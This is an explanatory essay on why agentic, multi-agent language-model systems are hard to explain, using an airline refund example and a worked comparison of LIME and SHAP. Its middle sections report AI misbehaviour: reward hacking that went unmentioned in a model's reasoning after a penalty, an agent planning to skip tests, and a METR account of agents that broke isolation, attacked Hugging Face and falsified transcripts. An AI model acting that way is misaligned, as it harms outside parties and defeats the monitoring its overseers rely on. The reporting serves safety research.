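# Explaining systems that combine language models, reinforcement learning and several agents, and where LIME and SHAP fail

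## The kind of system meant, and what it means to explain it

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to explain to people why an AI system behaved as it did. Two of its most widely used tools, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), come from a period when the systems being explained usually took one input, such as a loan application, and returned one output, such as a probability of default. Both score how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

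Many AI systems now consist of several programs, each built around a language model, that exchange messages, look up records, call other software and reach a result after dozens of steps. Their developers have shaped this behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outcomes and letting the system adjust. Explaining such a system involves more than relating one input to one output, and people who ask "why?" about it often want to know quite different things.

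### Language models and sampling

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This random choice is called sampling, and it means the same request can get different replies. Each choice also affects the ones after it, so a reply that happens to open with "Unfortunately" will probably be a refusal.

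A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each candidate word $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two words, "declined" with a score of 2 and "approved" with a score of 1. It picks "declined" 73% of the time at temperature $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$, and this share approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero.

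Such a model is a black box because its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an output from the billions of numbers inside it.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen, and it usually involves chance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done so far. In the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model serves as the policy. The history is then the text in the model's prompt, and the action is text that the model generates.

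The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a run, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula averages over runs because the policy is random. It measures a policy's results and has no term for the reasons behind them.

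*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways developers use reinforcement learning on language models. In the older use, the model sees one prompt, gives one reply and gets one score, typically from a second model that imitates human preferences, so the sum above has only one term. In the newer use, the model takes many steps in an environment it sees only partly, and the reward may come along the way or only at the end.

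Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained models in the newer way on 165 customer-service tasks, 50 of them for an airline. For each task they generated eight runs at temperature 1, with another language model playing the customer. A run earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. The training method then compared each run with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

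If two of the eight runs succeed, each success gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the text the model produced in the successful runs more probable and the text from the failed runs less probable. A pointless remark or a lucky mistake in a successful run gets the same positive score as the rest of that run.

### Agents, teams and traces

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes one turn of the loop. Given a goal and a first observation, the model samples reasoning text, called its chain of thought. It then samples an action based on the goal, the observation and that reasoning. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. The action is often a tool call, which is structured text that other software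 executes, for example to search for a flight or cancel a reservation.

Several agents can divide a job between them. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes teams in which each agent has a defined role, all agents use a shared memory, and a coordinating component assigns the work. In the simplest arrangement, the agents share a context, so whatever one agent writes becomes part of the text that the next one reads.

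A trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. Commercial software routinely collects traces. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* lists model responses, tool calls and work delegated to other agents, each with its recorded inputs and outputs. A trace gives the order of events, but that order does not establish that an earlier entry caused a later one.

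### An airline refuses a refund

Imagine an airline that uses three agents to answer its customers. A planner reads each request and divides up the work. A rule checker checks each case against the airline's written rules. A booking agent looks up and changes reservations, and writes the reply to the customer. The airline's engineers trained the team by reinforcement learning, based on whether it closes each support ticket (one customer's case) with the reservation database in the correct state.

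VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes a demonstration of a similar arrangement, in which one agent sorts requests and passes seat changes to a second agent and cancellations to a third. The airline's rules can come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Under those rules, an agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. It may cancel business-class reservations at any time, but economy reservations otherwise qualify only if the customer bought travel insurance, which covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons". Membership status makes no difference. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so compliance depends on the agents.

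A customer writes: "Please cancel my trip on Friday and refund me. My mother has gone into hospital. I have travel insurance and I'm a gold member." The reservation is in economy and four days old. The rule checker writes that the insurance covers only the passenger's own health, so the condition is not met, although the rules do not specify whose health counts. The planner passes this conclusion to the booking agent, which leaves the reservation as it is and tells the customer that economy fares are not refundable.

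### Five questions in one "why"

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues name end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties as people who need such systems to be transparent. A customer, an engineer and an auditor are enough to show how much their questions differ in the airline's case.

| Question | Who is likely to ask | What it means for the refund |
|---|---|---|
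| Which words of the request mattered? | Customer, auditor | Would the team have paid if the message had not mentioned the mother? |
| Which reasoning step mattered? | Engineer | Did the refusal hang on the narrow reading of "health"? |
| Which agent or message mattered? | Engineer, auditor | Was it the rule checker's verdict, or the planner's failure to question it? |
| Which training pressure mattered? | Engineer, auditor | Did the reward teach the team to refuse doubtful cases? |
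| Would it happen again? | All three | If the customer sent the same message tomorrow, would the answer be the same? |

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. For instance, the sentence about the mother may have changed the outcome, the rule checker may be at fault, and a second run might have ended in a refund.

Answering the question about training requires evidence from outside the trace, starting with how the reward worked. In τ-bench, a run succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one and the replies contain the required facts. Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement on replies because they found that it kept their models from learning the right tool calls. Training this way gives a team no reward for telling the customer the true reason. Refusing also leaves the database unchanged, so when refusal is the right outcome, a team that refuses for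 the wrong reason still gets the full reward. The answer key can also be wrong. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with no single correct result, even after revision. Outcome scoring remains common. For example, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) judges agents on τ-bench's successor by whether the final state satisfies the customer's request.

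Whether the refusal would recur can be measured, and Yao and colleagues proposed a statistic for this called pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent runs of the same task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, which they then average over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Every run of a task used the same customer instructions and database, and only the sampled conversation varied. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks almost every time and others erratically. A customer can therefore learn little from an average success rate about whether their own request would be refused again. Models have improved since, but they still sample their outputs,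 so results can still vary between runs.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

One way to answer such questions is to build a system whose workings people can inspect directly. The airline could write its cancellation rules as a short program that approves a request if the booking is under a day old, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business, or the customer has insurance and a qualifying reason. Anyone could then see which condition failed. But the last condition still requires something to judge whether a mother's illness qualifies, and the airline uses the language models for that sort of judgement.

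The alternative is post hoc explanation, which explains a system afterwards without changing it. LIME and SHAP are both post hoc methods, and Zhu and colleagues note that both treat the system as a black box and study only how its outputs respond to its inputs. LIME fits a simple weighted linear model to the system's outputs near one input and reports the coefficients. SHAP treats the input features as players in a game and reports each one's Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting that suits such tools as a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$ with one prediction to explain. An agent instead produces a sequence of states, actions and observations, $(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, s_T)$, which succeeds or fails as a whole.

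An explanation can convince people without being true of the system, whatever its source. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They argue that even designs described as "inherently interpretable" need to be checked for faithfulness. The booking agent's reply to the customer, "Economy fares are not refundable", is not faithful. It sounds like something an airline would say, and many customers would accept it, but the trace shows that the refusal depended on the insurance condition.

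The rule checker's reasoning text is harder to assess. It may report what caused the verdict, or it may give a plausible argument for a refusal that training had already made likely. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that reasoning text is self-reported and can differ from the real causes of behaviour, particularly when tool results or memory largely determine what the system does next. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes part of the problem to how developers train language models, which favours explanations that sound right.

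Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell this by looking would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked.

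That leaves indirect tests. A common one is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. If LIME gave the sentence about the mother a large score, the engineer could remove it and run the request again. Such tests rest on assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

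## Why the combination is harder to explain than its parts

An engineer could explain a single piece of the airline's team by running one language-model call many times and counting the replies, or by watching one trained agent until its usual behavior became clear. The combination is harder to explain because the pieces affect one another. When one agent makes a random choice, the next agent treats it as a fact and acts on it, and that action changes what the whole team observes afterwards.

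### One run out of many

A credit-scoring program always returns the same probability of default for the same application, so there is only one result to explain. The airline's team can produce different outcomes for the same message. Suppose it refuses the refund in 70 of 100 runs. "Why did it refuse?" could then mean "why is the refusal rate 70% and not 20%?" or "why did this run end in a refusal when 30 others did not?" Part of the answer to the second question is that the software happened to draw one word and not another.

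The number of possible runs grows very fast. Take three agents that each act ten times in a fixed order, and assume only two plausible continuations at every step. The team makes 30 choices, so the number of possible traces is

$$2^{3 \times 10} = 2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

Going through every set of choices at one per second would take 34 years. If the agents work in parallel and the order of their steps matters too, the steps in each set can occur in more than 5.5 trillion orders.

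These figures can be misleading, though. Estimating how often the team refuses doesn't require a billion traces, because 1,000 random runs will usually give the rate to within about three percentage points. The possible continuations are also rarely equally likely. If one continuation has a 90% chance at every step, the most likely trace occurs in about 4% of runs.

Because the number of possible runs grows so quickly with each step, engineers can't learn about a particular run by waiting for similar ones. If each step has two equally likely options, only one run in 1,024 makes the same first ten choices as the run the customer complained about, so a thousand repeats yield about one run to compare with it at step eleven. To study that step, engineers have to keep the first ten steps and generate the rest many times, which is called resampling.

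### Inputs that the system produces itself

An applicant fills in a loan form before the credit-scoring program sees it. An agent's later inputs, by contrast, depend on its earlier actions. With $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ as the policy, as before, and $o_{t+1}$ as whatever comes back from the environment, the probability of a whole run is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

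The history grows at every step, so by the end of a 30-step run the customer's message may be a small part of the prompt. The rest is mostly text the team wrote or records it chose to fetch.

When the input is fixed, an explanation only has to cover what each part contributed, but when agents choose what to look up, it also has to cover why each part is there. The fare class affects the booking agent's reply only because an agent looked it up. If that agent had opened the insurance policy first, the reply might have been different.

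The "effect" of a word becomes ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose again that the team refuses in 70% of runs. If the engineer deletes the sentence about the mother and reruns the whole system, the team refuses every time, because the customer no longer has a reason that the insurance could cover. The sentence therefore made a refund 30 percentage points more likely, even though this particular run ended in a refusal that discussed it. If the engineer instead deletes the sentence only from the booking agent's prompt and keeps the rule checker's verdict from each run, refusals stay at 70%, so the measured effect is zero. Statisticians call the 30 points a total effect and the zero a direct effect. Both are correct, so anyone explaining the system has to state which one they are reporting.

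### Causes that no prompt contains

The engineer can delete words from a prompt, but not the reward that shaped the agents, because it isn't in the prompt. Suppose two airlines have teams of agents with identical prompts, tools and rules. The first airline trained its team with a reward for leaving the database in the correct state. The second added a small bonus for every run that ended without a payment, and its team now refuses doubtful cases more often.

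Word-deletion tests might rank the same words highest for both teams. These tests change the prompt but not the training, so they cannot score the training's effect. Seeing what the bonus did requires comparing the two teams, or one team's model before and after training. Even then, the model may have learned something broader than either airline intended, such as to seek whatever its grader rewards.

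### Messages, memory and tools

When the rule checker sends the planner a verdict, the planner receives only the words, not the probabilities behind them. Suppose the checker applies a narrow reading of "health" in 70% of runs and a broad one in the other 30%. Sampling turns this into one definite statement, that the customer does not meet the condition. The planner and the booking agent both use that statement as evidence about the case, with no indication that another run could have produced the opposite verdict.

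An explanation of the booking agent's step alone would correctly cite the unmet condition, since the agent refuses almost every time it is given that verdict. But the explanation would miss the uncertainty in the checker's choice two messages earlier, because nothing at the booking step reveals it. An auditor could also mistake repetition for agreement. All three agents state in the trace that the insurance does not apply, but only one judged the question, and the other two repeated its answer.

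Memory and tools bring in causes from outside the run. Those that do not appear in the trace are hidden state. For example, the team's shared memory may hold a note from last month, or the company that supplies the language model may have updated it overnight. Two runs can then have identical traces up to the point where they diverge, and the traces will not show why they diverged.

Tools also let an agent alter what an investigator would want to inspect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes to it and left it unusable. The agent's text alone may not explain such an outcome, which also depends on how the computer was set up beforehand. Replaying a run exactly would require a full copy of the computer's state before the run began.

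### Layers acting together

These effects are harder to explain together because they don't simply add up. Suppose the shared memory contains a note from an earlier case that the insurance covers only the passenger's own health. Suppose also that training has led the rule checker to leave uncertainty out of its verdicts, because runs with hedged verdicts took longer and failed more often. The planner usually questions a verdict if the checker hedges it or if nothing in memory supports it. The refusal rates for requests like this customer's might then be as follows:

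| | Checker states its doubts | Checker leaves out its doubts |
|---|---|---|
| No note in memory | 10% | 15% |
| Note in memory | 15% | 70% |

The note alone adds 5 percentage points, and so does leaving out the doubts, but together they add 60. The extra 50 points come from the combination, so any method that gives each cause a single number needs a rule for dividing them. Testing the agents one at a time would probably miss the problem, because the planner questions doubtful verdicts when it can see the doubt, and the checker's terse verdicts do little harm when the memory is empty.

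A refusal can also make the next one more likely. If the planner saves the checker's verdict, the agents already have it on record when they handle the next customer with a sick parent. The refusal rate for the same request then differs between Monday and Tuesday, although nobody has changed a prompt, a model or a rule.

### Can the written reasoning fill the gap?

This picture is arguably too gloomy, because language-model agents write their requests, verdicts and plans in words. An engineer can open the airline's trace and find the exact sentence about the passenger's own health. Older teams of agents that learned to communicate through reinforcement learning often exchanged vectors, lists of numbers whose meaning emerged during training, so an observer could record every vector and still not know what any of them meant. Adding agents may even help, because an agent has to put a conclusion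 in a message before another agent can act on it, whereas a single model could leave it unwritten.

Such text has already helped people find causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect such text to keep helping. Sophisticated planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which applies a fixed number of processing layers to each token. A long enough chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text.

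But this argument applies only to long reasoning, and a tendency to refuse need not involve any. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took or the topics it considered). The rule checker may need to write out the dates and the fare class to reach a verdict. Its text could record that process accurately and still omit the influence of its training, because that influence requires no steps of its own.

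Researchers can measure how informative the text is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, uses a second model as a monitor and multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

If the monitor is looking for shortcuts, and it flags 90% of the runs that took one and clears 80% of those that did not, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. A good score applies only to the model as tested, since further training can change how openly the model writes.

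Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally also fell on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. A developer who tracked only those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was giving up its hacks. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

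In a similar run at Google, after the developers had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so someone reading its reasoning would still have caught most of them. But the result undermines any inference from silence to good behaviour. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In the airline's case, a penalty on verdicts that express doubt would soon reduce the doubts in the trace, and the engineers could not tell from the trace whether the cases had become any clearer.

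Developers can lose this evidence without making Google's mistake. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways this can happen. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or a model may start to reason internally instead of in writing. Rewarding only the answer can also alter the reasoning, because the same model produces both. The paper itself studies the damage from misspecified rewards, which favour something other than what the developers wanted.

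Some newer models write down less of their reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was unintentional. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports a wider decline among models that the UK AI Security Institute tested before release. It found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

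Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not reach the person who has to explain the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed vendors' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but withheld the full text. Anthropic offered the full text or a model-written summary, and some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. An airline that rents its language model might therefore have only a paraphrase of what the rule checker wrote, or nothing.

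### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigated why. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

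In some ways this record was as informative as one would expect readable text to be. METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and could even follow a custom as it spread. Two agents seem to have independently thought of creating a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. It would have been far harder to tell invention from imitation if the agents had exchanged vectors instead of text.

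Motives were harder to establish. METR had AI analysts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysts tagged every motive expressed in each agent's reasoning. They tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the program that scored the test, or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. Another agent had assigned the work in 25 cases, and 21 agents expressed a wish to help their peers. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that it had no time to check these classifications in detail, and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

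Other counts depended heavily on the criteria. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The analysts were another source of doubt. One omitted a large amount of data from a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR suspects that its own account may be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. They tried to check its work by hand, but messages and fragments of reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context.

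Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and about 7% contained tool-call entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of events is usually clear within one trace, but across a thousand traces METR had to rely partly on estimates to tell whether a message came before another agent's decision.

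METR's scans found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Google's result is a reason to treat that finding with caution, since a model can act on a motive without writing it down. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. That makes the pressure in Google's run less likely here, but a model could still leave a motive out of its reasoning for other reasons.

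The incident also shows several layers acting at once. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Many of them worked hard to get past a check they expected the scoring program to run on their transcripts. They had inferred this check from a paper about the test, but OpenAI had never implemented it. Messages from other agents then gave them further reasons to act. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on after noting that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

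Training may also have contributed. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they took up requests from the board so readily. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model after the incident, so METR could not remove a message from the board and rerun the agents to see whether they would still join.

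## How LIME and SHAP score a single prediction, and what the scores guarantee

LIME and SHAP rerun a system many times on altered inputs. METR could not do this with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Both methods are easiest to follow on a system without randomness.

Suppose that, before it had agents, the airline used a small program to judge cancellation requests. The program checked whether the customer had travel insurance (A) and whether a close relative was ill (B), and returned the chance that the airline would pay a refund. The same facts always gave the same number.

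| Facts in the request | Chance of a refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Insurance only (A) | 0.5 |
| Illness only (B) | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

A customer with both facts gets 0.9. How much of this comes from the insurance? For a customer with no sick relative, insurance raises the chance by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. For a customer who has one, it raises the chance by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Together the two facts do more than their separate effects would add up to, and statisticians call the surplus an interaction:

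$$0.9 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2$$

LIME and SHAP deal with this 0.2 in different ways.

### LIME fits a straight line near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier that a user can query. The user first describes the input in parts that people understand. For a text these are usually its words, each present (1) or absent (0), even if the classifier itself works on long lists of numbers. For a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. LIME then takes four steps:

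1. It makes many altered copies of the input, switching off a random selection of parts in each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the outputs, so that copies with large weights count most, and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

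$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that describes the copy. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, so the user never sees more than $K$ scores. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, to pick the $K$ words. It then fits their coefficients by least squares.

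The refund program has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. Take a weight of 1 for the customer's actual request, 0.5 for each copy that lacks one fact, and 0.1 for the copy that lacks both. LIME then chooses a constant $b$ and two coefficients to minimise

$$0.1(0.2-b)^2 + 0.5(0.5-b-w_A)^2 + 0.5(0.4-b-w_B)^2 + (0.9-b-w_A-w_B)^2$$

The solution is $w_A = 0.46$ for the insurance and $w_B = 0.36$ for the illness, with $b = 0.067$. If the user had asked for one fact ($K = 1$), LIME would have scored the insurance at 0.40 and left out the illness, even though removing the illness cuts the chance of a refund from 0.9 to 0.5.

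Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME. First, the parts of the input that LIME scores may be unable to express the real reason for a prediction. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no patch of the picture accounts for the label. Second, if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They pointed out that LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies and show this to the user along with the scores.

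### SHAP averages over the orders in which facts could arrive

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes its scores from game theory. They are based on how much each fact adds when the program receives the facts one at a time. If the insurance comes first, it adds 0.3 and the illness then adds 0.4. If the illness comes first, it adds 0.2 and the insurance then adds 0.5. A fact's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.40 for the insurance and 0.30 for the illness.

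For a set $F$ of features, with $v(S)$ as the payoff of a coalition $S$, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, which is ½ for each coalition here.

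These scores add up to 0.70, which is the payoff with both facts (0.9) minus the payoff with neither (0.2). This property is called efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They add two more properties. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its score in the first model must be at least as high. Their main theorem is that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

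The theorem needs a fourth property, symmetry, which requires that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition. Van Batenburg (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, constructed a method that satisfies the other three properties but not symmetry, because it always adds the features in one fixed order. If the illness always comes first, the insurance scores 0.5 and the illness 0.2, which also add up to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee had argued that consistency implies symmetry, but Van Batenburg showed that it does not, corrected the weights in their formula, and proved uniqueness with symmetry included. The correction does not change the ordinary Shapley value, but it shows that SHAP's equal treatment of every order is a choice, which is harder to defend when one event comes before another and causes it.

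Calculating the scores exactly is rarely practical. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 coalitions, and each needs at least one run of the model. One shortcut is to draw random orders, record what each feature adds, and take the average. In the refund program every random order gives the insurance either 0.3 or 0.5, so the average of 100 orders will typically be off by about 0.01. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets similar accuracy from fewer runs by fitting a linear model as LIME does, but with different weights:

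$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

$M$ is the number of features. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the line to pass exactly through both.

The approximations can rank features incorrectly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) ran the public SHAP software on decision trees with six to ten yes-or-no features, small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs, and it put more than eight pairs in the wrong order for about 30%. Their count treats a swap between two nearly equal scores the same as a swap between very different ones, so it is better evidence about rankings than about the size of the errors.

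### Why the two tools disagree

A linear model has no term for the interaction, so it cannot match all four outputs of the refund program. LIME and SHAP differ in where the error falls.

| Facts in the request | Program's output | LIME's line | Line through the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Insurance only | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Illness only | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
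| Both | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The Shapley calculation splits the interaction of 0.2 equally, so the insurance scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the illness scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. LIME adds 0.16 to each fact's separate effect, which gives scores of 0.46 and 0.36. These add up to 0.82, although the refund chance rose by only 0.70. LIME's total can be too high because the copy with neither fact has a weight of only 0.1, so a large error on that copy adds little to the weighted error that LIME minimizes.

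LIME's scores depend on its weights. With four equal weights, they would have been 0.40 and 0.30, the same as SHAP's, but only because there are just two facts. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement, and that the resulting scores can break local accuracy or consistency. This criticism is fair if the user wants to divide up a total, but it matters less if the user wants a good description of how the program treats similar requests, which was LIME's purpose. Without insurance, the chance of a refund would have been lower by 0.5. This customer might care about that number most, but neither tool gives it.

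Lundberg and Lee also compared their scores with people's judgments. They described a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked participants to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP, which gives each symptom +1, matched people's answers much better than the other tools did. But curing this patient's cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the +1 does not mean that the cough was making the patient sicker. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the study measured whether the scores were plausible.

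### What stands in for a missing part

"Without insurance" has a clear meaning in the refund program, but in many systems it is unclear what a missing part should mean. The rule for removing a part can change the result.

SHAP defines the payoff $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known features, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. This average is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications. One fills in the missing features with values from past data, as if they were independent of the known ones. The other replaces each missing feature with its mean, which is safe if the model is linear. For a yes-or-no feature, the mean can be a value that no real input has, such as 0.5 for whether a customer is insured.

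Suppose the airline fills in missing facts from past requests, of which half came from insured customers and one in five mentioned a sick relative, independently of each other. The program's average output over those requests is 0.41. It rises to 0.58 for insured customers and to 0.65 for customers with a sick relative, so the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[(0.58-0.41)+(0.90-0.65)\big] = 0.21, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12\big[(0.65-0.41)+(0.90-0.58)\big] = 0.28$$

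The illness now scores higher than the insurance, although the program and the customer haven't changed. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values, but the earlier ones compared the request with one that contained neither fact, and the new ones compare it with an average request. Fewer customers have a sick relative than have insurance, so the illness makes this request differ more from the average than the insurance does.

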